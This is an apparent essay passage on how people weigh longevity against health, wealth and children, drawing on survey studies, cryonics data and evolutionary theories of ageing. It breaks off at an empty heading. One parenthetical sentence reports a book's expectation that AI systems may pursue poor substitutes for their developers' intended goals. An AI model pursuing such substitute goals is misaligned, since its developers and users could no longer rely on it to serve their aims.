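Whether people refuse to give up years of life for better health depends heavily on the condition they would avoid. *What utility scores do mental health service users, healthcare professionals and members of the public attribute to different health states* reports how about 120 people valued several scenarios of mental illness. To escape the side effects of medication, 20% would give up no years. Only 5% would give up none to escape psychosis, and 49% would give up all ten years rather than live with it. Five people, about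 4% of the sample, refused to give up any years in every scenario, while seven always gave up the maximum. A refusal to trade therefore usually means that the person finds the condition bearable, though the five who always refused are closer to wanting a longer life whatever its quality.

In *Reporting and valuing one's own health*, patients with chronic conditions explained why they would not give up years of life to be cured. Many thought their lives were good enough. Others wanted to see their children grow up, or felt that their time was not theirs alone to give away. One participant with diabetes and poor sight said that giving up years would be "very egoistic" while there were children and grandchildren. Some of the Australians refused because they believed that life has value in itself or hoped to live long enough for a medical breakthrough.

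The Dutch survey found the same concern for family. Among people without children, 63% preferred a shorter life in good health, compared with 49% of parents. After allowing for age, health and other differences, van Nooten and colleagues found that parents gave up about a third of a year less, out of ten years, than people without children.

In most of the studies that Stalmeier and Roudijk collected, people who were married, employed, better educated or religious also gave up fewer years. Stalmeier and Roudijk suggest that questions about dying provoke psychological defences, and that people with high self-esteem or strong cultural beliefs have stronger defences and so give up fewer years. They do not claim to have proved this or ruled out other explanations. People with families, jobs and homes may simply have more to lose by dying early, which would predict many of the same results.

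There is no good evidence that people become steadily more, or less, willing to exchange years of life for health as they get older. Alabbad, Cochrane and Mitchell (2025), in *Preferences for health-related quality of life*, reviewed 28 studies of how the general public values states of health. Older people gave lower values than younger people in 13 studies and higher values in eight, and the other seven found no consistent relationship.

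The time trade-off also gives some reason to doubt the poverty results. On the same scale, the mean θ of 0.71 would make a year in poverty worth 0.29, while patients valued a year after losing an eye at 0.68. The two studies used different methods and different people, but a gap that large suggests respondents were reacting to more than material hardship.

### The price of a life-year

Economists usually measure the value of survival in money, starting from small risks because people accept payment for those. *Pandemic risk* explains that the figures come either from the extra pay for dangerous jobs or from surveys that ask people how much compensation they would want for a small increase in their chance of dying.

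Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,000 a year for a job that adds 1 in 10,000 to their yearly risk of death. Each year, they receive $10 million in total, and on average one of them dies from the added risk. Economists call the $10 million the value of a statistical life. If the workers have 40 years left on average, that comes to $250,000 for each year of life.

The value of a statistical life differs from what a person earns. *The global COVID-19 mortality cost report card* notes that compensation for a wrongful death usually covers lost earnings and medical costs, but not what the dead person lost by dying. The value also differs from the price at which anyone would agree to die. A worker who takes $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death puts the value of a statistical life at $10 million, but she might refuse any sum for certain death, and she could not pay $10 million to escape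 it.

There are several problems with valuing an end to ageing at $350 million per 20-year-old, which is $250,000 multiplied by the 1,400 years they could expect to live without ageing.

As a person spends more on safety, she might give up holidays first and eventually food, so each further dollar reduces her wellbeing by more. Researchers cannot infer from small payments how quickly this loss grows. Decerf and colleagues tried to derive θ from published values of a statistical life and found that plausible assumptions gave anything from 0.04, where poverty hardly matters, to 0.94, where it is almost as bad as death. Because the range was so wide, they asked people directly.

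The amount people will pay to reduce a health risk also depends on how high their risk already is. In *Baseline risk and marginal willingness to pay for health risk reduction*, parents whose risk of heart disease was 40% below average would pay at least 70% more for the same further reduction. The study therefore questions the usual practice of multiplying one price by the number of cases avoided. A treatment that ended ageing would change people's risks far more than this, so today's prices might not apply.

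The value of a much longer life also depends on how much distant years count. If every year counts equally, 1,400 years are worth 35 times as much as 40. If each year counts 3% less than the one before, which is one of the two rates that Decerf and colleagues use, even an endless life is worth only 44% more than another 40 years. We cannot tell which weighting is right from the choices people make about this year's risks, because hardly anyone making them is thinking about life centuries from now.

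The large sums that business plans and policy papers attach to longevity can rest on extrapolation of this kind. Felizzi (2025), in *Economic impact of biomarker-based aging interventions on healthcare costs and individual value*, models treatments that slow the pace of ageing from age 50 and puts an individual's willingness to pay at up to 6.7 million Swiss francs. The figure comes from a formula for lifetime wellbeing, not from offers to pay. It equals about 90 years of the median income among the 249 Swiss adults whom Rodrigues dos Santos and colleagues surveyed about cryonics. It may be defensible as an estimate of how much better off someone would be, but not as a prediction of what customers would spend.

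Asking people to exchange years of life for income avoids questions about small risks. However, *New findings from the time trade-off for income approach* reports that many participants refused to trade. Their refusals may reflect their real preferences or an objection to the exercise. The estimated value of a life-year also varied greatly with the procedure.

### Survival against having children

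For many people, having children is the most important thing that competes with a longer life, and evolutionary theory offers possible reasons why. There is little evidence on how people weigh the two. The closest thing to a direct measure comes from a Dutch study, *Health state utilities for infertility and subfertility* (Krol, Nap and colleagues, 2019), which used a time trade-off to value infertility. Respondents imagined being 38, wanting a child and having 45 years left to live. They then chose between 45 years of infertility, in otherwise perfect health, and a shorter life without fertility problems.

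Respondents valued a year of childless infertility at 0.792 on average, after an adjustment that gave later years slightly less weight. A respondent whose answer matched that average would give up about 12 of the 45 years. For someone who already had three children and wanted another, the average was 0.868, which corresponds to giving up about eight years.

Eight years of life seems a lot to give up for the ability to have a fourth child, and respondents may have given up imaginary years rather easily. Many also struggled with the task. Krol and colleagues could use only 676 of the 994 completed questionnaires, because the other respondents failed a check that asked whether they preferred good health to poor health over the same number of years. Only a third of respondents wanted children or more children, or wished they had had them, so most were imagining a situation they were not in.

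The women surveyed in *Preferences for breast cancer risk reduction among BRCA1/BRCA2 mutation carriers* (Liede, Mansfield and colleagues, 2017) had much more reason to take the question seriously. All 622 carried a mutation that gives women a high risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and none had yet had either disease. They repeatedly chose between two imaginary medicines that differed in how far they cut the risk of breast cancer, in how they affected fertility, and in five other ways. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much each feature mattered to the women.

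Women who wanted children valued keeping their fertility more than a larger cut in their risk of breast cancer. To them, the difference between a medicine that left fertility intact and one that ended it mattered 1.4 times as much as the difference between a 40% and a 90% cut in risk. For a woman with a 60% lifetime risk, those cuts would lower it to 36% and 6%. Among women who did not want more children, the difference in risk reduction mattered 7.6 times as much as the difference in fertility.

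Breast cancer is often curable, however, so these women were not weighing fertility against certain death. They were also thinking back to when they learned of the mutation, a median of four years earlier. Their actual decisions offer some support, since 77 of the 554 women who had never taken a preventive drug such as tamoxifen gave wanting to get pregnant as a reason. But far more, 287, said their doctor had not recommended one.

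Patients who already have cancer face the choice more directly, and the research on them consists mostly of small interview studies. Some of the young women in *Thoughts about fertility among female adolescents and young adults with cancer* could have considered a second-best treatment that might preserve some fertility but slightly lower their chance of long-term survival. Several worried much more about never having children than about the added risk of dying, and felt that their doctors had assumed survival came first. One put survival first because she could not have children if she died. *Negotiating Reproductive Identity After Cancer*, a 2026 review, includes a study of 20 women with breast cancer who put survival before fertility, especially the younger and childless ones. None of these studies establishes how large a risk of death patients would accept to remain fertile.

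The study of heart disease found that parents would pay the same amount for a given small reduction in their own risk as in their child's. If they valued their children's survival far above their own, one would expect them to pay more to reduce the child's risk. But equal payments don't prove equal concern, because a parent who stays healthy also protects the child.

In a survey in western Iran, *An exploratory study to estimate cost-effectiveness threshold value for life saving treatments*, people said they would pay an average of $1,355 for treatment to save a family member's life and $862 to save their own. But the answers varied widely, the overall pattern of payments did not differ significantly between the two, and "family member" could mean a parent or a spouse as well as a child.

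People find it distressing to trade away a child's years. Participants in *‘Like holding the axe on who should live or not’*, who valued health states for an imaginary ten-year-old, described the task as horrible or grotesque. Most still shortened the child's life to spare the child the more severe states.

These findings suggest that children can be a reason to want a longer life as well as a reason to give up years. Some people would accept a shorter life to have a child, but parents are less willing than others to give up years for their own comfort, because they want to spend that time with their children. Both groups value a longer life partly for the people they would share it with.

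### Cryonics as a test of behaviour

Cryonics is the closest people can come to buying indefinite life. Providers cool the body of someone who has just died to −196 °C and store it. The hope is that future medicine will be able to revive the person and cure whatever killed them, including old age, but nobody has been revived so far.

Interest in cryonics is fairly high in surveys. In the Swiss survey by Rodrigues dos Santos and colleagues, 20.1% of respondents, about 50 people, were interested in cryonics or had signed up. They cite similar figures from earlier surveys in the United States (20%) and Germany (22%). Yet according to research from 2021, only about 3,100 Americans, roughly one adult in 80,000, had made arrangements. In the same research, 6% of respondents said they had decided to undergo the procedure, which would be more than 15 million people if it were true of all American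 adults.

The survey figures probably overstate real interest. The Swiss respondents first read a description that presented cryonics as an experimental form of emergency medicine, and the authors' affiliations include two cryonics organisations. Respondents could also tick "interested" without having to complete the paperwork or discuss the decision with a spouse. 45% of respondents said their family's wishes mattered in arrangements for after death.

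Cost must explain part of the gap. Preservation typically costs $180,000 to $220,000, about two years' income or more for the median respondent. Only 3.6% of respondents knew this, so most of those who expressed interest did so without knowing the price. Openness to cryonics was unrelated to income, but this is weak evidence that cost doesn't matter, because so few respondents knew the price.

Doubt about revival is at least as good an explanation. Only 15.7% of the Swiss respondents thought there was a good chance that cryonics would eventually work. In a survey of 334 American physicians, more found revival implausible (47%) than plausible (27.9%) (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026, *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*).

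The same physicians gave a median estimate of a 25.5% chance that a brain preserved under ideal conditions would still hold much of the information behind memory and personality, so that revival might be possible one day. Ideal conditions meant that the patient was preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, and that brain scans and biopsies showed intact structure down to the connections between cells. The estimate is not the chance that the patient would live again. In an earlier survey, neuroscientists put the chance of adequate preservation under ideal conditions at 40%.

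An actual customer also needs the team to arrive in time, the organisation to survive for decades or centuries, and somebody to develop a method of revival and choose to use it. *Cryopreservation of Animals and Cryonics* lists some of the damage that method would have to repair, including harm from lack of oxygen and from the chemicals that prevent ice. Different tissues also need different preservation procedures, but a cryonics patient gets one for the whole body. If three further conditions each had an even chance of being met, 25.5% would fall to about 3%.

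Even a 3% chance of revival would be worth $200,000 if values derived from small risks could be scaled up. A person who valued her life at $10 million, as the imaginary workers appear to, should pay that much for any chance above 2%, provided she valued the new life as much as her present one. Hardly anyone pays it, perhaps because most people think the chance is lower, care less about a life among strangers in a distant century, or don't have $200,000.

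The Swiss survey suggests that people's openness to cryonics depends more on whether they think it will work than on whether they want a long life. Those who thought it had a good chance of working were considerably more open to it (a correlation of 0.42). Although 25.7% of respondents said they would live indefinitely if they could, Rodrigues dos Santos and colleagues found no significant link between that wish and openness to cryonics. The small number of people who sign up for cryonics is therefore poor evidence that people would turn down a longer life if a treatment were known to work.

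## Why evolution gave up long life for reproduction

Natural selection shaped both human ageing and people's usual wish not to die. It favours traits that raise fitness, an organism's expected genetic contribution to later generations. A longer life raises fitness only if it leads to more surviving descendants. When long life and reproduction conflict, genes that produce more descendants spread, even though the animals carrying them die sooner.

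Ageing still looks puzzling, because an animal that stayed young would have more time to breed. The nineteenth-century biologist August Weismann thought that death removed worn-out individuals for the good of the species. Williams (1957), in *Pleiotropy, Natural Selection, and the Evolution of Senescence*, objected that few wild animals live long enough for such a mechanism to kill them, and that it is hard to see how selection could have produced it. Weismann's argument is also circular, because he assumed that old animals are worn out.

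### Why selection weakens with age

Peter Medawar set out a better explanation in a lecture from the early 1950s, which he reprinted in *The Uniqueness of the Individual*. He imagined a laboratory with 1,000 test tubes that never become more fragile. Accidents break 10% of them each month, and a steward replaces the broken ones. After some years the stock contains 100 tubes in their first month, 90 in their second, 81 in their third, and so on. Old tubes are rare only because they have been at risk for longer.

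Suppose the tubes now reproduce, all at the same rate whatever their age. The older age groups leave fewer offspring than the younger ones because they contain fewer tubes. An inherited flaw that shattered every tube at the age of five years would hardly matter, since fewer than one in 500 last that long. The flaw would be serious but not disastrous at one year, because only about a quarter of tubes live that long and most offspring are produced earlier, but it would be catastrophic at one month. Selection against a harmful gene is therefore weaker the later in life the gene acts, so genes that do harm only in old age can build up over the generations, a process biologists call mutation accumulation.

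Medawar's real-life example was Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited disorder of the nervous system. Its symptoms most often begin between the ages of 35 and 39, and by then many carriers have already had children.

According to the mutation accumulation theory, ageing occurs because selection fails to prevent it. Williams thought this explanation was incomplete, because athletic records and death rates show that men decline in their thirties, when they can still father children. Selection should oppose that decline, so he reasoned that the genes behind it must bring some benefit. He proposed that many of them help early in life and do harm later, an idea now called antagonistic pleiotropy (pleiotropy means that one gene has several effects). He imagined a gene that hardens a growing child's bones and, decades later, hardens the arteries.

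Whether such a gene spreads depends on the size of each effect, *m*, and on the share of lifetime reproduction that it touches, *p*. Williams multiplied the effects together:

*W* = (1 + *m*₁*p*₁)(1 + *m*₂*p*₂)…

Selection favours the gene if *W* is above 1. Suppose the gene raises survival by 2% before maturity, when all reproduction lies ahead (*p* = 1), and lowers survival by 30% at an age when only 5% of expected reproduction remains (*p* = 0.05). Then *W* is 1.02 × 0.985, or about 1.005, so the gene spreads even though its late harm is 15 times its early benefit.

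Medawar illustrated the same trade-off by comparing unageing test tubes that reproduce at 10% a month with tubes that reproduce at 11% but burst at the age of two. Only 8% of tubes would live that long anyway, so bursting reduces their lifetime offspring by about 8%. The higher birth rate adds 10%, so the tubes that burst increase faster.

Williams also predicted that all the body's systems would decline at a similar pace, since selection would act most strongly against whichever failed first. He concluded that ageing could not have just one or a few causes and that a fountain of youth was impossible. The argument is a good reason to doubt that any single drug will stop ageing, but it does not show that many repairs together would fail.

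### Hamilton's formula and its limits

The biologist William Hamilton put the decline of selection into mathematical form in 1966. In the notation of Rose, Rauser and colleagues (2007), in *Hamilton's Forces of Natural Selection After Forty Years*, the strength of selection on survival at age *x* is proportional to

*s*(*x*) = Σ *e*^(−*ry*) *l*(*y*) *m*(*y*), summed over every age *y* above *x*

Here *l*(*y*) is the chance that a newborn survives to age *y*, *m*(*y*) is the average number of offspring that a survivor has at that age (*m* had a different meaning in Williams's equation), and *r* is the population's growth rate. In a growing population, *e*^(−*ry*) gives later births less weight, because offspring born early start reproducing sooner. Dividing *s*(*x*) by the length of a generation, *T*, gives the effect on fitness of a small proportional change in survival at age *x*.

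The strength of selection on survival at a given age, *s*, equals 1 before the first age of reproduction, falls with each age at which the animal can breed, and reaches zero after the last. In a population of constant size that loses a tenth of its members each year at every age, and whose members breed from birth, *s* is about 0.35 at age 10 and 0.04 at age 30. Selection would therefore favour a gene that raised survival at 30 by 1% only about 4% as strongly as one that did the same for newborns.

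Once *s* is close to zero, the strength of selection hardly differs from one late age to another. Rose and colleagues argue that this is why death rates in large laboratory populations of flies level off at very late ages, after they have already become high.

Hamilton (1966), in *The moulding of senescence by natural selection*, claimed that no conceivable organism could avoid this weakening of selection, which would make ageing inevitable. Baudisch, in *Inevitable aging?*, shows that he did not prove this. His result holds for genes that add a fixed amount to the yearly risk of death. If a gene raises the risk by a percentage, it does more damage at ages when the risk is already high, and selection against it can grow stronger with age. In Baudisch's models, species that keep growing after they begin to breed may do best by not ageing at all. This account fits the hydra better than Hamilton's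 does, because the hydra's risk of death stays level throughout adult life.

### The cost of repair

Thomas Kirkwood's disposable soma theory explains ageing through the use of limited resources, where Medawar and Williams had explained it through genes. The soma is the body apart from the germ line, the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm. Only the germ line has to last from generation to generation, and the energy an animal uses to repair its soma is not available for offspring. Kirkwood and Rose (1991), in *Evolution of senescence*, combine this trade-off with weak selection late in life to explain why ageing is so widespread.

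In a toy example of this trade, one kind of animal repairs its body fully and has 0.6 offspring a year. Another repairs only part of the damage and has 1.0 offspring a year, but the remaining damage adds 0.02 to its yearly death rate. Both also face extrinsic mortality, which is death from causes that repair does not prevent, such as predators or accidents. If birth and death rates stay constant throughout life, an animal's average number of lifetime offspring is its yearly birth rate divided by its yearly death rate.

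| Extrinsic hazard a year | Repair | Average life in years | Lifetime offspring | Yearly growth rate if nothing limits the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Full | 10 | 6.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | Partial | 8.3 | 8.3 | 0.88 |
| 0.01 | Full | 100 | 60 | 0.59 |
| 0.01 | Partial | 33 | 33 | 0.97 |

In the dangerous environment, partial repair produces more offspring, because full repair preserves a body that something will probably kill soon anyway. In the safe one, full repair produces almost twice as many. The two strategies tie at an extrinsic hazard of 0.03, where each leaves 20 offspring. (The example leaves out one feature of real ageing. Unrepaired damage accumulates, so the extra hazard would grow with age instead of staying at 0.02.)

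Williams had likewise predicted that low death rates among adults would lead to slow ageing. Birds, which can fly away from danger, outlive mammals of similar size, and tortoises outlive much larger reptiles without shells. Williams had reliable maximum ages for 45 bird species. The only two that could not fly, the ostrich and the emu, were among the four shortest-lived despite their large size. *The evolution of ageing*, a 2024 review, describes a close link between extrinsic mortality and lifespan throughout nature.

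### What limits the population

Despite this evidence, *Evolutionary ecology of senescence and a reassessment of Williams' 'extrinsic mortality' hypothesis* (Moorad, Promislow and Silvertown, 2019) argues that formal theory shows Williams's reasoning to be wrong. The last column of the table shows why. In a population that grows without limit, the growth rate is the better measure of fitness, and here it equals yearly births minus yearly hazard. By this measure, partial repair wins by 0.38 at both levels of danger, so the reversal disappears.

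de Vries, Galipaud and Kokko (2023), in *Extrinsic mortality and senescence*, explain this with imaginary bats and mice that have five young each time they breed. A bat has a 60% chance of surviving to each breeding season and a mouse a 20% chance. Being able to breed twice instead of once raises a bat's lifetime offspring by 60% and a mouse's by only 20%, which seems to favour longer lives in bats. But because bats survive so well, their population more than triples between the first litter and the second, and the second litter makes up a much smaller share of it. The two effects cancel out, and breeding twice raises the yearly growth of both populations by the same 17%.

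No population grows for ever, so the outcome depends on how crowding stops growth. If crowding cuts all birth rates by the same proportion, a population with full repair in the safe environment stops growing when births have fallen to a sixtieth of their maximum. A newcomer with partial repair would then leave only 33/60 of an offspring on average in its lifetime, so its line would die out and the reversal would return. But if crowding adds the same hazard for everybody, partial repair keeps its advantage of 0.38 and takes over in both environments.

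When de Vries and colleagues simulated ten ways of limiting a population, Williams's prediction held if crowding reduced the number of young or their chances of finding a place in the population. If crowding mainly killed older adults, more extrinsic mortality instead favoured slower ageing. They suggest that the patterns seen in birds and bats may be indirect evidence that crowding in nature mostly harms the young. Even so, it is not safe to infer that humans age as they do simply because our ancestors led dangerous lives.

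### Fertility and longevity in humans

If bodies trade repair for reproduction, we might expect people with fewer children to live longer. Westendorp and Kirkwood (1998), in *Human longevity at the cost of reproductive success*, tested this using British aristocratic genealogies going back to the eighth century. Among women who lived to at least 60, the longest-lived had fewer children and had their first child later. Aristocrats are a useful group because few were poor, but their records are incomplete. Gavrilova, Gavrilov and colleagues (2004), in *Does Exceptional Human Longevity Come with High Cost of Infertility?*, found that genealogies left out children of long-lived women. After they corrected the records, the link between long life and childlessness disappeared.

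Even accurate records could not settle the matter, since poor health can both prevent births and shorten life, which would hide any shortening of life caused by having children. Results from other populations conflict. More fertile women had shorter lives in a study of very old Chinese people, but longer lives among the Amish.

A more drastic comparison is between castrated and uncastrated men. In *The Lifespan of Korean Eunuchs* (2012), Min, Lee and Park used a family register of court eunuchs, who adopted sons to continue their lines. The 81 eunuchs with known lifespans lived to 70 on average, 14 to 19 years longer than uncastrated men of similar social rank. The register may have missed eunuchs who died before they could adopt an heir, and life at court may have differed in other ways. Castration also removes most of a man's testosterone, so the eunuchs could have lived longer because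 they had less of the hormone, not because they were spared the demands of fathering children. *Investigating the association of testosterone with survival in men and women*, a British genetic study, found that testosterone appeared to reduce survival.

The largest body of evidence is genetic. Long and Zhang (2023), in *Evidence for the role of selection for reproductively advantageous alleles*, analysed 276,406 unrelated people in UK Biobank, a database of genetic and medical information on about half a million Britons. Most participants are still alive, so the study first compared the genes linked to their reproduction with those linked to their parents' ages at death. Genes linked to an earlier first birth also tended to be linked to shorter-lived parents, with genetic correlations of −0.80 for mothers' age at death and −0.66 for fathers'. The correlations were much weaker for the number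 of children a man had fathered, at −0.33 and −0.29.

Long and Zhang then gave each participant a score for genetic tendency to have a first child early. Expected survival from age 40 to 76 was 80.0% in the third with the highest scores and 83.9% in the third with the lowest. They also examined 583 genetic variants associated with reproduction. Of these, 123 affected survival to 76, and for 98 of those 123, the version that promoted reproduction reduced survival. In random sets of comparable variants, about 25 affected survival, and the effects were split almost evenly between the two directions.

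Having children did not explain the whole pattern. Among people with the same number of children, those with genes for earlier or longer reproduction still had lower survival. People with two children survived best, ahead of those with none, one or three, which does not suggest that each child simply shortens a parent's life.

There are good reasons to doubt that these results measure bodily repair. Long and Zhang note that a gene that reduces educational attainment might lead people to have more children and die younger. Such a gene would fit the definition of antagonistic pleiotropy, but its effect would depend on how modern society treats people with less schooling. That explanation also fits the finding that correlations were stronger for the timing of births than for their number. Participants were also healthier than the general population and all of European descent, and the study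 could not follow survival past 76.

Xiang, Tanwar and colleagues (2025), in *Early menarche and childbirth accelerate aging-related outcomes and age-related diseases*, also link early puberty and early childbirth in women to faster ageing. The evidence that some human genes help reproduction and harm survival is fairly strong, but there is only weak evidence that a person would live longer by having fewer children.

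Long and Zhang report that versions of genes that promote reproduction seem to have become slightly more common among people born between 1940 and 1969. Over roughly the same period, birth rates fell and world life expectancy at birth rose, from 46.5 years in 1950 to 72.8 in 2019. Those genes would produce the opposite trends, but living conditions, medicine and contraception had far larger effects than genes.

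### Menopause and grandmothers

In Hamilton's formula, the strength of selection falls to zero once an animal can no longer have offspring, yet women often live for decades after menopause. Williams suggested that menopause might be an adaptation. As a woman of 45 or 50 grew weaker and pregnancy became more dangerous, she might leave more surviving descendants by raising the children she already had than by risking another birth. On this view, a mother is still reproducing in the evolutionary sense until her youngest child can manage alone.

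The grandmother hypothesis extends the argument to grandchildren. If older women feed and look after their grandchildren, genes that keep those women alive and healthy can spread even though the women have no more babies. *Grandmothering, Menopause, and the Evolution of Human Life Histories* (Hawkes, O'Connell and colleagues, 1998) developed the idea from work with the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania among whom older women gather much of the food that young children eat. *Fitness Benefits of Prolonged Post-Reproductive Lifespan in Women* (Lahdenperä, Lummaa and colleagues, 2004) found that Finnish and Canadian women in past centuries gained about two extra grandchildren for every ten years they lived beyond 50. Some of that gain may reflect family health or wealth that helped both grandmothers and grandchildren.

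Williams believed that women past menopause were extremely rare for most of human evolution. He cited 173 prehistoric skeletons, only three of which belonged to people over 50. If that were right, selection would have had few grandmothers to act on. However, it is hard to tell an adult's age at death from old bones. Gurven and Kaplan (2007), in *Longevity Among Hunter-Gatherers*, also found that foragers who reach adulthood most commonly die at around 70.

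If the grandmother hypothesis is correct, reproduction and long life did not always conflict in human evolution. Selection could have lengthened women's lives because older women helped the young. That would still be selection for more descendants, and it would favour survival only for as long as a grandmother helped her family more than she burdened it.

### What selection left people wanting

In *Thou Art Godshatter*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky explains why people's desires differ from what selection favours. Nobody had an explicit concept of genetic fitness until the twentieth century, and earlier animals could not have worked out that eating fat in autumn would help them breed in spring. Selection instead produced brains that found rewarding whatever had usually led to descendants. People came to enjoy rich food and sex, seek status, love their children and fear many of the things that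 could kill them.

These desires can stop increasing fitness when circumstances change. Contraception lets people have sex without having children, and most people who use it feel no conflict with their nature. *A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that sperm banks have to pay donors. A man whose main goal was to spread his genes would pay the sperm bank. Births per woman fell in every region of the world between 1950 and 2023, and in the most industrialised regions they fell from between three and four to two or fewer.

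Falling birth rates show that hardly anybody tries to have as many descendants as possible, but they do not show that people have stopped wanting children. Parents who expect their children to survive may choose to have fewer, and others may be unable to afford as many as they would like. Many people want children very much, including the women at high risk of breast cancer who valued their fertility more than a larger reduction in that risk.

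The same supplement includes a thought experiment that sets genes directly against longer life. Suppose doctors could replace all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery, leaving the child's personality unchanged but preventing all illness and extending healthy life. The child would no longer carry the parents' genes. If Anyone Builds It predicts that most parents would come to welcome the treatment once it had proved safe. That is only a guess about a choice nobody has faced, and many Americans told pollsters that they would refuse a much milder treatment. But it is hard to imagine parents refusing it just to preserve their DNA. (The book's own concern is AI, and it expects that AI systems could likewise end up pursuing poor substitutes for the goals their developers intended.)

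The evolution of ageing does not show that people value mortality, though people who think that death gives life its proper shape sometimes argue that it does. On Medawar's account, selection was too weak to remove harm that appears late in life, and on Williams's, the harm was a side effect of something useful early in life. Neither account implies that ageing benefits the person who ages or that selection favoured death for its own sake. Even if selection had favoured death, it would not follow that people value it, because they do not value every trait that evolution gave them. For example, women ask for relief from the pain of childbirth, which selection left painful and dangerous.

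A more careful version of the argument is that human ambitions and relationships developed in lives of a certain length, and so might not suit a life of 1,000 years. This is a reasonable worry about what a very long life would be like, but it gives no reason to think that people value ageing or death.

Supporters of life extension sometimes make the opposite inference, that endless life is valuable because people fear death. A woman who jumps out of the way of a car wants to avoid being killed now, but we can't infer from this whether she would like to be alive in 10,000 years. Fear is also an uncertain guide to what people value on reflection. A nervous passenger may be terrified during a flight and still think the trip worth taking, and a parent may fear death and still run into a burning house for a child.

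Selection also had little opportunity to shape what people want at very advanced ages. If it was too weak to keep the arteries of 90-year-olds healthy, it was probably too weak to adjust their will to live. Their desire to go on living may be left over from a fear of death that was useful at 20, and so may vary a good deal from person to person. This is consistent with the responses of the Portuguese centenarians, about a third of whom wanted to live longer and about a third of whom did not, though their health and company explain part of the difference.

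None of this makes the desire for a long life mistaken, because knowing how a desire arose does not tell us whether to keep it. Love of music and love of children also have evolutionary histories, and few people think less of them for that. Yudkowsky makes the same point about the human taste for novelty and challenge.

### Whether mortals would outcompete the ageless

According to one evolutionary argument, even if people wanted to stop ageing, groups that went on ageing and reproducing would eventually replace them. *Second-order selection against the immortal*, a blog post, describes a scenario in which some people take a pill that stops ageing and others refuse it. The mortals have children and die, producing a new generation about every 30 years, while the ageless have few children or none. Only the mortals adapt genetically as the climate, diseases and technology change.

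The post borrows the idea of second-order selection, which favours lineages for their ability to improve rather than their current fitness. In an experiment begun by Richard Lenski in 1988, some lineages of bacteria grew more slowly than their rivals at first but later took over because they were more likely to acquire further useful mutations. The post suggests that mortal organisms might overtake ageless ones in the same way.

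Mortals would outbreed the ageless only if the ageless had fewer children or had them much later. Mortals with three surviving children per couple would become about 3,300 times as numerous in 20 generations, so a group that had stopped having children would lose its share of the population. But people could stop ageing and still have children. When a reader raised this, the author argued that the ageless would still adapt more slowly if they went on breeding for centuries, but conceded that the argument does not really apply if they have their children young and then stop. The reader was not persuaded that breeding for centuries would be a disadvantage either, because an ageless woman who had a child every five years for 1,000 years would have 200, compared with perhaps ten for a mortal.

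The toy example supports this. Partial repair left more offspring in a dangerous environment because full repair used energy that could have produced 0.4 more offspring a year. If a drug did the repair instead, an animal could have 1.0 offspring a year without the extra hazard, and would leave 10 in a lifetime instead of 8.3. A treatment for ageing that took no energy from reproduction would therefore give people a reproductive advantage, unless it changed how many children they wanted or were allowed to have.

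The argument also assumes that the two groups stay separate, compete for the same resources and pass on their choices to their children. But they might intermarry, and the children of mortals might take the pill. Genetic adaptation over many centuries might also matter little to people who could edit their genes or invent technology such as better air conditioning. The post concedes that cultural change might matter more than genetic change, but leaves open which group that would favour, since the ageless would have more experience and the mortals more young minds.

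In *On Evolved Values*, the economist Robin Hanson makes a broader argument that does not depend on ageing. He predicts that with enough further evolution our descendants, biological or artificial, will consciously value having more descendants, because those who do will leave more of them. He sees no way to avoid this except to stop evolution or slow it drastically. Doing so would take a powerful government over the whole civilisation, and he thinks it would not be worth the risk of stagnation.

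If Hanson is right, the ageless would be in danger only if they had too few children, as would mortals. His prediction assumes that parents reliably pass on a desire for large families to their children, which the steep fall in birth rates since 1950 gives some reason to doubt. It also concerns who will be common in the distant future and doesn't show what is worth wanting. Hanson accepts that people may prefer keeping their current values to winning this competition, but warns that people like them would then make up a shrinking share of the future population.

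## Fewer long lives or more short ones

People who compare possible futures need not prefer the one with more people in it, even though natural selection favours having more descendants. If a planet can support a limited number of people at once, longer lives leave room for fewer births. Anyone comparing such futures has to decide whether ten 80-year lives are better or worse than one 800-year life.

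### A survey of 198 British people

*Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes the most direct evidence on this choice, the British survey of imaginary populations that the philosopher Julian Savulescu ran with Brian Earp and colleagues. The table gives three of the choices respondents faced, with the life-years in each population.

| Fewer, longer lives | Life-years | Preferred by | More, shorter lives | Life-years | Preferred by |
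|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million people living 100 years | 200 million | 69% | 64 million people living 75 years | 4,800 million | 31% |
| 2 million people living 200 years | 400 million | 52% | 64 million people living 100 years | 6,400 million | 48% |
| 2 million people living 200 years | 400 million | 36% | 8 million people living 150 years | 1,200 million | 64% |

In every row, the larger population also has more life-years. Anyone maximising either lives or life-years would have chosen it each time, and anyone who wanted lives to be as long as possible would never have chosen it. The majority fitted neither pattern, since they preferred 100-year lives to 75-year lives even with 96% fewer life-years, but would not extend lives from 150 years to 200 if that meant three-quarters fewer people.

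With so few respondents, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, so the 52% may not be a real majority. But the 69% and the 64% are enough to contradict all three simple rules.

Support for the longer lives fell from 69% to 36% across the rows. It would have been the same in every row if the public were divided between people who always maximise life-years and people who always maximise length, so that division can't explain the results either. If everybody answered every question, at least 33% of them switched sides.

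Going from 75 years to 100 and going from 150 to 200 both make a life a third longer. Respondents paid far more for the first gain than they would for the second, so the starting length must have mattered a great deal. Savulescu puts the turning point at about 150 years.

These answers are hard to explain by adding up the value of individual lives. Two million lives outweigh 64 million only if each is worth more than 32 times as much, and hardly anybody thinks that one life of 100 years is worth 32 lives of 75. A rule that counted only the years beyond 100, and treated every shorter life as a loss, would fit all three majorities, but it would also imply that the world gets worse whenever somebody is born who will live happily to 80. More likely, respondents thought mainly about how good each life would be and gave little weight to the number of people.

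They may also have thought of a 75-year life as cut short, since Britons can now expect to live past 80, or pictured the larger worlds as crowded. Another survey question described 120 years as a "natural lifespan", which would fit preferences changing between 100 and 150 years.

In 2025, Savulescu described the research as unpublished and summarised it only briefly. He did not say how the researchers recruited respondents, or whether "2 million" meant everyone who would ever live or everyone alive at one time.

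### Whether people misjudge totals

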